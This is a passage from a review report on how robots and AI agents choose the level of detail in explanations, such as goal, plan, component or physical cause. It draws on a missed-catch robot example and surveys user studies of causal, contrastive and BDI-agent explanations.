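The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the exception, the planner had left out the step of going to the living room to deliver a book. When the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. Users usually ask about the behaviour that surprised them, in this case movement, but its cause may be in a different part of the robot, in this case the planner.

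Checking for failures first avoids this mistake but allows others, because the selector can choose an explainer before it processes the question. Suppose the robot recommends a mushroom pizza and then gets stuck on its way to the kitchen. If the user asks why it chose mushrooms, the selector will find the failed skill and pass the question to the navigation explainer. The test could not expose this problem because each situation had one issue to explain, and the questions were about it. The selector also checks only the latest plan, so a question about yesterday's delivery may get an answer about today's.

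The problem may also have started somewhere other than the part that failed. If speech times out because the robot tried to say too much, the speech explainer will correctly report the timeout, but it can't explain why the text was so long, because another part of the robot decided what to say. Love and colleagues' general design allows one explainer to call another, but their implementation makes little use of this. REFLECT is less prone to this kind of error because it gives the language model everything observed before the failure, which lets it trace an empty gripper at 44 seconds to a noise at 36 seconds.

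With the missed catch, the selector might detect no failure, because the arm carried out its command and the tracker eventually locked on. The choice would then depend on the question's wording, and "Why did you swing at nothing?" points to the arm, even though the arm worked correctly.

A safer selector would identify the event from the question, then look for a fault in what led to it. For the pizza question, it would start from the recommendation and ignore the failed trip, which happened later. For the missed catch, it would start from the swing and work back through the command to the tracker. This takes more work than HEXAR's first stage because the selector needs a record of which parts depend on which. Love and colleagues' robot already has some of this information, since its skill for asking for help uses the navigation and speech skills.

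### Choosing by user or by question

A designer could avoid these difficulties by sorting users into types and giving each type its own level. Rosenthal and colleagues found that researchers tended to want a detailed account of CoBot's whole trip, while other people might want only a general account of what happened near their own office. Love and colleagues' design also lets the selector consider the user's type, although the version they tested does not.

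*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) opens with a similar idea. In its first example, a rover tells an ordinary operator that it needs a new battery pack to observe a sandstorm. It can give the lead designer of its decision software just the number of the pack it is carrying, because the designer knows that some packs can't last long enough. But the explanations that the paper calls personalised are tailored to the plan that the person expected, and the method has no input for the person's job. A designer and a trainee who both expected the rover to drive straight to the rock would both hear about the 75% threshold.

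Their demonstration with a real robot shows how much an explainer can learn about a person from their question. The robot is putting away groceries and asks a human to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A naive user asks why it doesn't finish the job itself, and the explanation is that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom, and the explanation is that this grip would make the robot collide with the table. The expert gets a more detailed answer because the question was more detailed.

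Choosing the level by question also limits the damage from a mistake. An explainer that misreads one question gives one bad answer, but one that classes an engineer as a layperson may keep answering at the wrong level until someone corrects the label. The same person may also need different levels at different times, as Dennett's chess example shows.

Knowing the type of user helps more when the question is vague, and it can help the explainer choose words even when the fact to report is clear. Suppose a visitor and a technician both ask "What happened?" after the missed catch. The late lock-on explains the miss to both. The explainer can tell the visitor that the robot saw the ball too late to reach it, and tell the technician that the tracker locked on at 0.35 seconds but needed to by 0.2. But if the technician asks whether the robot was trying to catch the ball or waving, the right answer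 is about the goal, and an explainer that chooses the level by job title will wrongly describe the tracker.

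## When should an explainer skip a level, go down or stop?

An explainer that has found the right answer, such as the late tracker, still has to decide what else to include.

People make similar decisions whenever they answer a question. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) sets out maxims that people in a cooperative conversation expect one another to follow. The two maxims of quantity, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, are that a speaker should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. If the user told the agent to catch the ball, "It was trying to catch the ball" breaks both maxims, because it repeats what the user knows and leaves out what they asked for. It can also mislead the user. On Grice's account, hearers assume that a speaker has a reason for saying something, so a user who hears the goal restated may conclude that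 it had been in doubt.

A program needs a more exact instruction than "as much as is required". Researchers have proposed rules for which parts of an explanation to leave out.

### Dropping the middle of a causal chain

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains the behaviour of an agent that learnt from rewards to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build supply depots or barracks, train marines, or attack. The researchers drew a graph of what affects what in the game, and their program learnt the strength of each effect while the agent trained. For example, building a depot leads to more depots, which lead to more soldiers, which lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings, which earn the reward.

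A *complete* explanation of an action gives the whole chain,

action → X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ,

where Xₙ is what earns the reward. A *minimally complete* explanation keeps only the first and last links, so it mentions X₁, Xₙ₋₁ and Xₙ. The last link is there because people usually explain actions by their goals. The first is there because a distant goal doesn't explain why the agent took this particular action. The depot chain has only three variables, so in the researchers' own example the rule drops nothing.

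For "why not?" questions, the program also works out the chain for the action the user expected, under conditions in which the agent would have chosen it. It then keeps only the variables whose values differ between the two cases. In one example, the agent builds a depot when the user expected barracks. The answer mentions the goal and the number of depots, which is one in the actual case and three in the imagined one, but omits the number of soldiers, which is 22 in both.

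Madumal and colleagues assume that the explainer knows nothing about what the user knows, so the rule drops the middle of a chain whether or not the user could fill it in. This is a risk in the case of the missed catch, where dim light blurred the image, the blur made the tracker lock on late, and the arm then started too late to catch the ball. With only the first and last links, the explanation would be that dim light blurred the image and that the arm started too late to catch the ball. This omits the tracker, which is the part a technician could adjust.

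To test the explanations, the researchers divided 120 people into four groups. One group only watched clips of the game. Another also read explanations from an older method, which cites the variables an action is likely to increase. The other two groups read causal explanations, with one reading ordinary ones and the other reading more detailed ones that included the small steps within each action. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

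Participants scored an average of 8.53 out of 16 with no explanations, 8.97 with the older method, 10.90 with ordinary causal explanations and 10.20 with detailed ones. Scores were significantly higher with ordinary causal explanations than in the first two conditions, and there was no sign that the extra detail helped. The differences in trust were not significant. This is good evidence for causal explanations but weak evidence for leaving out the middle of a causal chain, because the researchers did not compare shortened chains with complete ones. Participants could also look up omitted links in a diagram of the relevant part of the causal graph, which appeared beside each explanation.

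Sometimes the user needs the middle link in a causal chain. In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote a total of 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour. The participants often referred to a later action that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks so that the agent could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from yesterday's storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

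The follow-up's program predicts which later action the current one enables, and adds it to the explanation. The older explanation was that the agent trained a marine to get more units, with the goal of destroying the enemy's units and buildings. The new one adds that training marines enables an attack. The same kind of answer would suit a user who asks why the robot's arm stays still at the start of a throw. The explainer could say that finding the ball enables the robot to move its hand to the right place, and that this movement causes the catch.

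In a study with 90 people, the new explanations were clearly better than the older causal ones in only one of three scenarios. In a battle and a rescue mission, people correctly predicted the agent's next action somewhat more often with the new explanations, but the differences could have been due to chance. In the third scenario, where people had to help the agent build something, they chose their own next action correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations and 50% with the older ones. The researchers leave the reason open. A likely reason is that people helping an agent need to know what it will do next, and the added link includes that information.

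### Dropping what both cases share

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens explanations by using the contrast case. In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or expensive coffee from a shop. It has money, both cards are available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card and makes coffee in the kitchen.

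If a user asks why it got its own card, an explainer that ignores the contrast case cites six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Even this list leaves out the goal of getting coffee. Winikoff drops any goal that the agent could achieve in several ways, because the option it chose is more informative. Anyone who hears that the agent wanted kitchen coffee can work out that it wanted coffee.

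If the user asks instead why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, only two factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The other four would have been the same with the colleague's card. The program drops the goals and conditions above both actions in the goal tree, but keeps the choice where the two actions branch. It also drops whatever made earlier actions possible. Winikoff bases this on Grice, arguing that a user who asks about one action implies that it was the first unexpected one.

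These rules don't shorten the explanation if the contrast case branches off near the top of the tree. If the user asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, Winikoff's definitions keep all six factors, even though two of them, Ann's absence and the agent's preference between cards, have nothing to do with the shop. The rules remove only what the two cases share, so irrelevant factors can remain. If the user doesn't mention an alternative, the program keeps every factor that matters for at least one possible alternative. The shop is one of these, so the program again keeps all six.

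The savings are larger in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten factors.

People did not always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, who judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone after reading full explanations, shorter contrastive ones or none. When they then compared the two kinds in six situations, they tended to prefer the contrastive explanation in two and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Those who had read contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who had read full ones. In two situations, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system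 had acted correctly than people who had read none.

One situation in which people preferred the full explanation shows how a short answer can fail if it is based on the wrong contrast case. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was only that it had a spatula. That answers a user who expected the robot to toss the pancake, which was the program's contrast case. A user who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which the program had left out.

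### A rule for choosing the level

Madumal and colleagues' rule shortens a single causal chain, and Winikoff's shortens a list of reasons. Neither rule covers the choice between levels, such as whether to cite a goal or a faulty component. The following rule, an untested synthesis made for this report, applies the same ideas to that choice. It assumes that the explainer has already checked what the question takes for granted.

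1. Start at the top, with the goal, and work down through the plan and the components to the physical causes.
2. At each level, compare what happened with what the user expected. Pass over the level if the two agree, or if the user already knows how they differ.
3. Answer at the first level that remains.

If aᵢ describes what happened at level *i* and cᵢ describes the contrast case at that level, the explainer answers at the smallest *i* for which aᵢ ≠ cᵢ and the user doesn't already know the difference.

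The rule starts with the goal because a difference in goals usually produces differences at the levels below. A robot that is waving has a different plan from one that is catching a ball, and moves its arm differently. An explainer that started with the arm's movements would find a difference straight away but miss the reason for it.

For the missed catch, the comparison looks like this:

| Level | What happened | What the user expected | Decision |
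|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | catch the ball | catch the ball | pass over, because they agree |
| Plan | find the ball, then move the hand, which arrives late | the same steps, with the hand arriving in time | pass over, because the user saw that the hand was late |
| Component | the tracker locks on at 0.35 seconds | it locks on within 0.2 seconds | answer here |
| Physical cause | dim light | enough light | keep for a follow-up question |

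When the user asks, "Why did you miss?", the robot therefore replies, "My camera tracker found the ball 0.15 seconds too late for my arm to reach it." The user asks why the tracker was late. This is a new question, so the explainer applies the rule again, and the contrast case is now a tracker that locks on in time. The goal and the plan are the same in both cases, and the user has just heard about the tracker, so the robot goes down to the physical cause and replies, "The dim light blurred the image." The user asks whether a lamp would help. The robot says it would, because in good light the tracker locks on after 0.15 seconds. The user switches on a lamp and throws the ball again.

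The explainer can't always be sure what the user knows. It can assume they know whatever they have said or seen and whatever it has already told them, and it can infer more from the plan they expected, as with the lattice of models. If it is still unsure whether the user knows the answer at some level, it can mention that level briefly. For example, a robot could say, "I was trying to catch the ball, but my tracker found it too late." The first clause adds only a few words, and it tells a visitor who thought the robot was waving what it was trying to do.

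### Going up, and differences at two levels

A follow-up question sometimes needs an answer from a higher level. Suppose the user hears about the late tracker and asks, "Then why did you swing at all?" The contrast case is now an arm that stays still. The goal is the same in both cases but the plan is different, so the answer is one level above the tracker: "I didn't check whether I still had time to reach it." An explainer that went down a level for every "why?" would mention the dim light, which helps explain why the robot missed but not why it swung.

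The rule can also stop too soon if the two cases differ at more than one level. Imagine that the user expected the robot to use its right hand, but it reached with its left, which needs 0.7 seconds instead of 0.6. The ball still passes at 0.8 seconds, and the hand would arrive at these times:

| | Dim light (lock-on at 0.35 s) | Good light (lock-on at 0.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 1.05 s | 0.85 s |
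| Right hand | 0.95 s | 0.75 s |

The robot catches the ball only when it uses its right hand in good light. The rule finds the difference in the plan first, so the robot would explain the miss by saying it used its left hand. A user who then told it to use its right hand would see it miss again, because the light is still poor.

To avoid this, the explainer can change the factor it is about to cite to what the user expected, and check whether the expected outcome follows. If it doesn't, the explainer adds the next level that differs. Here, the robot should reply that it used its slower hand and that its tracker was also late. In the original case, the late tracker is a sufficient answer on its own, because a lock-on within 0.2 seconds would have led to the expected outcome.

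### When to stop

An explainer can do well to stop at a level where the user can act on the answer. The user with the lamp can't do much about a slow tracker but can do something about dim light. A technician who can adjust the tracker may be satisfied with an explanation one level higher. If the explainer knows what the user can change, it can therefore offer the next level down without waiting for another question.

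An explainer can also stop when the user asks nothing more, but silence is poor evidence that the explanation worked. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that designers should treat explanation as an exchange over several turns. In one of its illustrative scenarios, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, that it has noticed something she should discuss with her doctor. When she asks what it was, the app replies with how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and a score for how reliably she takes her medicine. The reply is accurate, but she reads it twice, puts the phone down and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. An app that judged explanations by whether users asked further questions would count this one as good. If it had checked whether she knew what to tell her doctor, it would have found that she needed more explanation.

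Finally, the explainer has to stop where its knowledge ends. Grice's maxims can conflict here, because a speaker should give enough information but not say things without adequate evidence. If the robot recorded the lock-on time but not the brightness of the room, it may suspect the light but can't confirm it. It should say that the tracker was late and that it doesn't know why. If it has evidence that dim light is a common cause, it can add that, but it should make clear that it is only guessing about this case.

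Each answer could prompt another question, so a conversation could in principle go on for ever. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) prove in *Providing personalized Explanations* that a conversation tailored to the user will end, given certain conditions. In their model, an explanation is a tree of statements, with the claim at the root and the starting assumptions at the leaves. A user understands it if they can justify every assumption and every step. After each explanation, the user reports which parts they followed. The explainer then rules out any explanation with a part the user can't justify. From the rest, it prefers those with the fewest parts it is unsure about, and then those with the fewest steps.

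For example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because illness causes fluid loss. The user accepts that they are ill but doesn't see why illness would cause fluid loss. The chatbot could go down a level and explain that step, but it judges this too complicated. It gives a different explanation instead: illness makes people thirsty, and thirsty people should drink.

The proof assumes that the explainer knows at least one explanation the user can understand, that it has only finitely many to choose from, and that the user's reports are true. Each failed explanation reveals an assumption or a step that the user can't justify, which rules out at least that explanation. Because the list is finite and true reports never rule out an explanation the user can understand, the explainer must eventually reach one that works. If it doesn't know any such explanation, the conversation ends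 when it has none left to offer. Luo and colleagues also point out that a user can understand an explanation without accepting it. For example, a police officer can understand that a driver was speeding to get to a party and still not accept that as an excuse.

### When users read too much into an answer

Users' reports of their own understanding may be wrong, because people can misread an explanation and still feel sure that they understood it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with an AI system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people about several kinds of explanation. One was a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Another was a set of curves showing how the score would change if only one factor changed.

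People mostly read the displayed information correctly. When an explanation lacked something they wanted to know, they rarely noticed the gap and instead made assumptions to work out an answer. All nine used the shape or size of the curves to judge which factors had mattered most to the current score, but the curves don't show that. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because reading them correctly depends on details the explanations hide. Showing people several explanations side by side didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Some took apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

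The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that works in four steps. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the current explanation can provide it. If not, it explains why not, and then gives the user another explanation that can. In a study with 316 people, some saw only an explanation, some also used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and some used the full version. All of them then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised this as follows:

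| | Explanation only | Chatbot explains what is missing | Chatbot also supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of factors | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation did answer, improving from 67.6% to 80.4% for the chart, which suggests that the chatbot hadn't simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. A more serious concern is that the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two chatbot versions, because those groups took almost the same time. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

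The answer about the late tracker is leaky in the same way. A user who hears it may reply, "I'll order a new tracker", and ask nothing more. They can act on the answer, but they have inferred that the tracker is faulty, which a late lock-on doesn't show. The explainer should point this out and go down one more level, to the dim light, so that the user buys a lamp instead of a new tracker.

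## Which levels do people prefer, and which help them?

A user who hears about the late lock-on and orders a new tracker may be happy with the explanation. Most experiments on explaining agents' behaviour would count that explanation as a success, because the researchers ask people what they think of an explanation and don't test what they can do with it.

### Feeling informed

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both how accurately 100 people identified an agent's goal from explanations and how they rated those explanations. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and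 picked the agent's goal from the four. They did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation, then rated on a five-point scale how easy the task was and how well the explanation helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Goal identified (guessing: 25%) | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
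| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People found the sentence almost as helpful as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. Its lead over the bottom two comes largely from the agent that was trying to lose a life. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign.

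The sentence and the picture each explain a single action, and most people could not infer the agent's goal from them. An explainer therefore shouldn't rely on users to infer the higher levels from a lower one. The same explanations might still help a programmer who wants to know why the agent turned left, but Towers and colleagues did not test this.

### Goals, beliefs and preferences

Most studies of BDI agents test whether people prefer to hear about the agent's goal or about the beliefs that made the action possible. Older work on how people explain each other's behaviour suggests that the answer depends on whether the action happened. In 1984, John Leddo, Robert Abelson and Paget Gross found that people judged two reasons together to be a likelier explanation of an action than either reason alone, but they did not find the same advantage when people explained why an action had not happened.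 This makes sense if an action needs both a goal and the right conditions, so that one missing condition is enough to prevent it.

Maaike Harbers and colleagues (2010) compared four ways for a BDI agent to explain itself by asking 20 people which explanations they found most useful. In the same year, Joost Broekens and colleagues had 30 people rate explanations for usefulness and naturalness, and concluded that different types of action need different types of explanation. Frank Kaptein and colleagues (2017) compared children with adults and found that the adults more strongly preferred explanations that cite a robot's goal.

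These researchers gave people one goal or one belief at a time. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested whether one is enough. Their participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM, which knows that its owner gets home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. The owner usually walks or cycles, but today SAM has bought a bus ticket without being asked. The researchers built five explanations out of four ingredients:

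- *Beliefs*: no bicycle was available, and money was.
- A *valuing*, which is a preference among the options: the bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the owner.
- A *link* to a later step: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the owner could take the bus.
- A *desire*: SAM wanted the owner to be able to catch the bus.

People most liked explanations that combined the beliefs and the valuing. Explanations with the valuing alone and those with all four elements tied for second, ahead of the beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire. Including the valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for the beliefs and 1.7 for the desire. Including the link cut the odds by 69%.

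The preferred explanation is also the shortest one that rules out both alternatives the owner had in mind. The missing bicycle rules out cycling, and the time saved rules out walking. Mentioning SAM's desire adds nothing, because anyone who has just been sent a bus ticket can tell that SAM wants them to catch the bus. The result may therefore show that people like answers that address the alternatives they have in mind, whatever kinds of information those answers contain.

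Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short. Their winning explanation supports this, but the valuing alone did as well as the full explanation, so a single factor can work well if it is the right one. The evidence against links is weaker. Only the full explanation had a link, and people may have disliked its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko report that Harbers and colleagues' participants also rarely chose links. But a similar link helped people who were building something with Madumal and colleagues' agent, so knowing the next step may help people even if they dislike being told about it.

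### When the goal is news

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether people want to hear an agent's goal. In Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 33 people from universities looked at a picture of a kitchen with a robot in it and read short descriptions of the robot doing something unexpected. In the researchers' main example, the user asks the robot to clear the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations for each situation they read about, from 1 to 5:

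| The explanation contains | Average rating |
|---|---|
| the key facts behind the action (such as the dishwasher being closed) | 4.38 |
| the same facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| the action itself | 1.53 |

Stating the goal did hardly better than restating what the robot was doing. Goals mattered more in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the driving experiment from the first section. People watched animations of traffic and explained what a blue car did, with a separate prompt for each of the three modes of explanation. Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how far the rater thought the explanation dealt with the car's goals,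 desires or intentions.

The results probably differ because of what the participants already knew. In the kitchen, the user had given the order and so already knew the goal. In the driving study, the people who wrote the explanations knew where the blue car was going, but the researchers didn't tell the raters. An explanation that mentioned the car's purpose therefore told the raters something new. If this is right, both results follow from the rule of skipping whatever the user already knows, and neither shows that people prefer one level in general. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would be easy to show the same animations to one group that knows the car's destination and another that doesn't.

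The driving study is weaker evidence about the modes themselves. Explanations written for the purpose and mechanism prompts scored higher than those written for the counterfactual prompt, but by similarly small amounts (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The counterfactual prompt also asked people to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, rather than asking for an explanation. One poorly rated response was only that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. Nearly three-quarters of the explanations mixed at least two modes. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones in a simpler setting, where a program decided whether somebody was over the drink-driving limit.

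Gyevnar and colleagues also conclude that people like explanations by purpose as much for a self-driving car as for a human driver. They told half the writers that the car drove itself, but their questions to the raters always referred to a self-driving car. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations were equally good whether or not the writers were told this. It did not test whether raters would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person was driving.

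### What people take "why" to mean

People can also rate an answer about purpose highly because they take the question to be about purpose. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2020), 100 adults read why-questions, such as why a mononykus (a dinosaur) has such a long tail. For each question, they chose whether the person asking really wanted to know how the feature came about or what its purpose is. They chose purpose 86% of the time for animals and 95% for artefacts such as a baking tool full of holes. For non-living natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose "how" 87% of the time.

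Another 100 people, who never saw the word "why", chose which of the two questions they would rather have answered. The pattern was much the same. Most chose the purpose question for animals (75%) and artefacts (92%), and the "how" question for natural things (80%). People therefore seem to want a certain kind of information before anyone offers them an explanation. In later experiments with 880 participants, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022), in *Understanding "Why"*, found that people accepted an answer about a thing's purpose even when it was explicitly not a cause. People who prefer to hear about purpose may do so because they think the question was about purpose, rather than because they think purpose explains more.

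Joo and colleagues asked about lasting features of things, so the 95% doesn't justify answering every why-question about a robot with a goal, even though a robot is an artefact. Someone who asks "Why does the robot have a camera?" is asking about a lasting feature and probably wants to know its purpose. But "Why did it miss?" can't be answered with a purpose, because the miss didn't have one.

### Detail that adds nothing

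If people sometimes want to know "how", an explainer might add a mechanism just in case. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor studied whether lower-level detail impresses people even when it explains nothing. They wrote explanations for findings in six sciences, from physics to social science, and half the participants read versions with added detail from the next more fundamental science. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is near. The good explanation is that they are defending their territory, and the bad one just restates that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. To both, the researchers added that aggression is associated with higher testosterone levels. All versions were about the same length.

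On a scale from −3 to 3, the 259 participants gave explanations with the extra detail an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Explanation quality made a much larger difference, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. For social science, the extra detail lowered the ratings. Among the 147 participants who were online workers, it raised ratings mainly for bad explanations, from 0.52 to 0.99.

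This result would worry anyone who judges explanations by ratings, but the effect may not be real. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar and sometimes identical materials and did not find the effect. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt from 2023. That study also failed to find a clear difference between good and bad explanations, so it probably couldn't have detected a smaller effect. Wilson and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the effect is weaker than Hopkins and colleagues thought, or has faded since.

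People are therefore unlikely to rate a robot's explanation of the missed catch highly if it includes the brightness of every pixel. In the kitchen survey, too, people rated the longer lists of beliefs and intentions lower than the few facts that mattered.

### Explaining only what is surprising

The kitchen survey also covered when a robot should explain itself. Participants rated how surprised they were by each action, from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. The fitted model implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all wanted an explanation, as did about 89% of those at the middle of the scale. These estimates are less certain than the published margins of error suggest, because the analysis seems to treat the 120 answers as independent although they came from only 33 people.

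Wang and colleagues turned these results into a two-part procedure for BDI robots. To decide when to explain, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) for each action *a*, made up of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot is about to do something outside the set, it explains the action and adds it to the set, so it won't explain the same step twice. It can keep different sets for different users, because someone who didn't hear the order to clean the kitchen may not know why the robot is going there.

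To decide what to include, the robot collects the conditions under which it adopted its current plan and the plans above it in the goal tree. It then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of those conditions. It reports the conditions and the actions up to that point. In the cups example, it would report that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open the door.

The paper's formula would not produce this explanation, because it collects conditions only from the plans above the current one. The closed door is presumably a condition of the current plan, which is to open the dishwasher if needed. The paper's verbal description includes the current plan, so the error in the formula is easy to correct.

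The procedure has a bigger limitation when explaining failures, because it checks for unexpected actions but not unexpected results. The user expects a catching robot to find the ball, move its hand and close its fingers, in that order. The robot would therefore offer no explanation after the missed catch, even though the miss surprised the user. Wang and colleagues have built a prototype in Jason, the BDI language used for the beer-fetching robot, but they have not yet tested it with users.

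### Prediction and repair

Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, let people ask a robot for more explanation and tested whether they could then fix the problem. The robot arm sorted cubes onto shelves by reading their codes. The researchers planted two errors: a cube that wasn't in the robot's database and a cube out of its reach. The robot's explanations varied in how detailed they were and whether they gave a reason. The robot first reported only that an error had occurred. If the user asked what the error was, it described the error in more detail, and if the user asked why it happened, it gave a reason. The answer giving the reason was brief in one version of the dialogue and detailed in the other.

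Of ten participants, five corrected the error with the brief version and eight with the detailed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study didn't include a comparison with a robot that gave the whole explanation at once, so it can't show whether moving between levels helped. The repairs also don't show that people understood the error, because the robot's sample answers to "why" include an instruction, such as to swap the cube or move it inside the square. A user could follow the instruction without reading the reason.

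An older experiment comes closer to comparing levels. In *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), participants played an office worker trapped by an earthquake while a robot explained the way out. The researchers' program learnt to explain the situation at a high level, for example by reporting a power cut, and to give details such as broken glass or a fire only when the person needed them. They compared it with two earlier methods that gave all the details, either spread out over the journey or in an order meant to be easy to follow. The new program needed 4.3 explanations on average, compared with 9.3 and 9.0 for the earlier methods, and people found it less mentally demanding.

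After each explanation, participants named the next action in the plan. The reported accuracy was 94.4% with the new program, and 86.6% and 77.5% with the others. These figures are hard to interpret because Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also describe the 94.4% as the share of human responses that their program matched (51 of 54), which would measure how well the program predicted people. The other two percentages can't be shares of 54 responses, so the researchers may have calculated them differently.

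A more promising measure is how many of the robot's actions participants questioned. The researchers had inserted three random actions among the robot's 36 to see whether people would question them. Participants questioned 3.2 actions on average with the new program, and 4.7 and 7.2 with the older ones. This suggests that high-level explanations made them less suspicious of sensible actions, although a count can't show whether they questioned the three random ones.

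The best evidence that explanations improve prediction is still Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft experiment. But all of its causal explanations linked actions to goals, so it doesn't show which level improved prediction. Winikoff and Sidorenko, Wang and colleagues, and Gyevnar and colleagues collected only opinions. Even when researchers ask about understanding, they often collect opinions. Winikoff, for example, asked people how much they agreed that they knew from the explanation how the system works. Studies with users are unusual in some parts of the field. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explaining agents that learn from rewards, only 16 of which included one.

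Many of the participants also had nothing at stake. They read about a hypothetical bus ticket purchase, or looked at a still picture of a kitchen and were told that the robot had surprised them. Someone clearing away dirty cups in a real kitchen might have less patience for an explanation that scores 4.38 out of 5 on a questionnaire. Apart from Kumar and Edan's ten participants, people in these studies also mostly didn't choose their level of explanation. Their follow-up questions would have been better evidence of what they wanted than their ratings.

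The missed catch could be a better test. Researchers could give each participant one of the four explanations, let them ask for others, and then describe some new throws. Someone who has understood the timing should predict that the robot will catch a throw that lasts one second even in dim light, because the hand arrives at 0.95 seconds. They should also predict that it will miss a 0.7-second throw even in good light, because the hand can't arrive before 0.75 seconds. Participants could then choose one thing to buy for the robot, and the researchers could count how many of those who gave the explanation the top rating chose a new tracker.

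## When is a high-level explanation true to the mechanism beneath it?

Someone rating an explanation on a questionnaire can't tell from its wording whether it describes what happened inside the agent. Suppose a second robot has no camera and no goal, and replays a recorded arm movement whenever its microphone picks up the thrower's shout. If every throw follows the same path, this robot will catch the ball, and "it moved its hand there to catch the ball" will fit everything it does. The explanation is still false, because nothing in the robot depends on where the ball is. If the ball is thrown to the other side, a robot that is trying to catch it will move its hand to the new place, but the replaying robot will repeat the same movement.

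Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call explanations that have no connection to an AI model's workings "just-so" stories. They point out that a neural network's owner can list every number in it and every operation on those numbers, but that it is harder to say when a simple account, in terms people understand, is a faithful simplification of that list. Their answer builds on the work of Beckers and Halpern (2018), who asked in *Abstracting Causal Models* when a model of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions is faithful to a model of that person's neurons.

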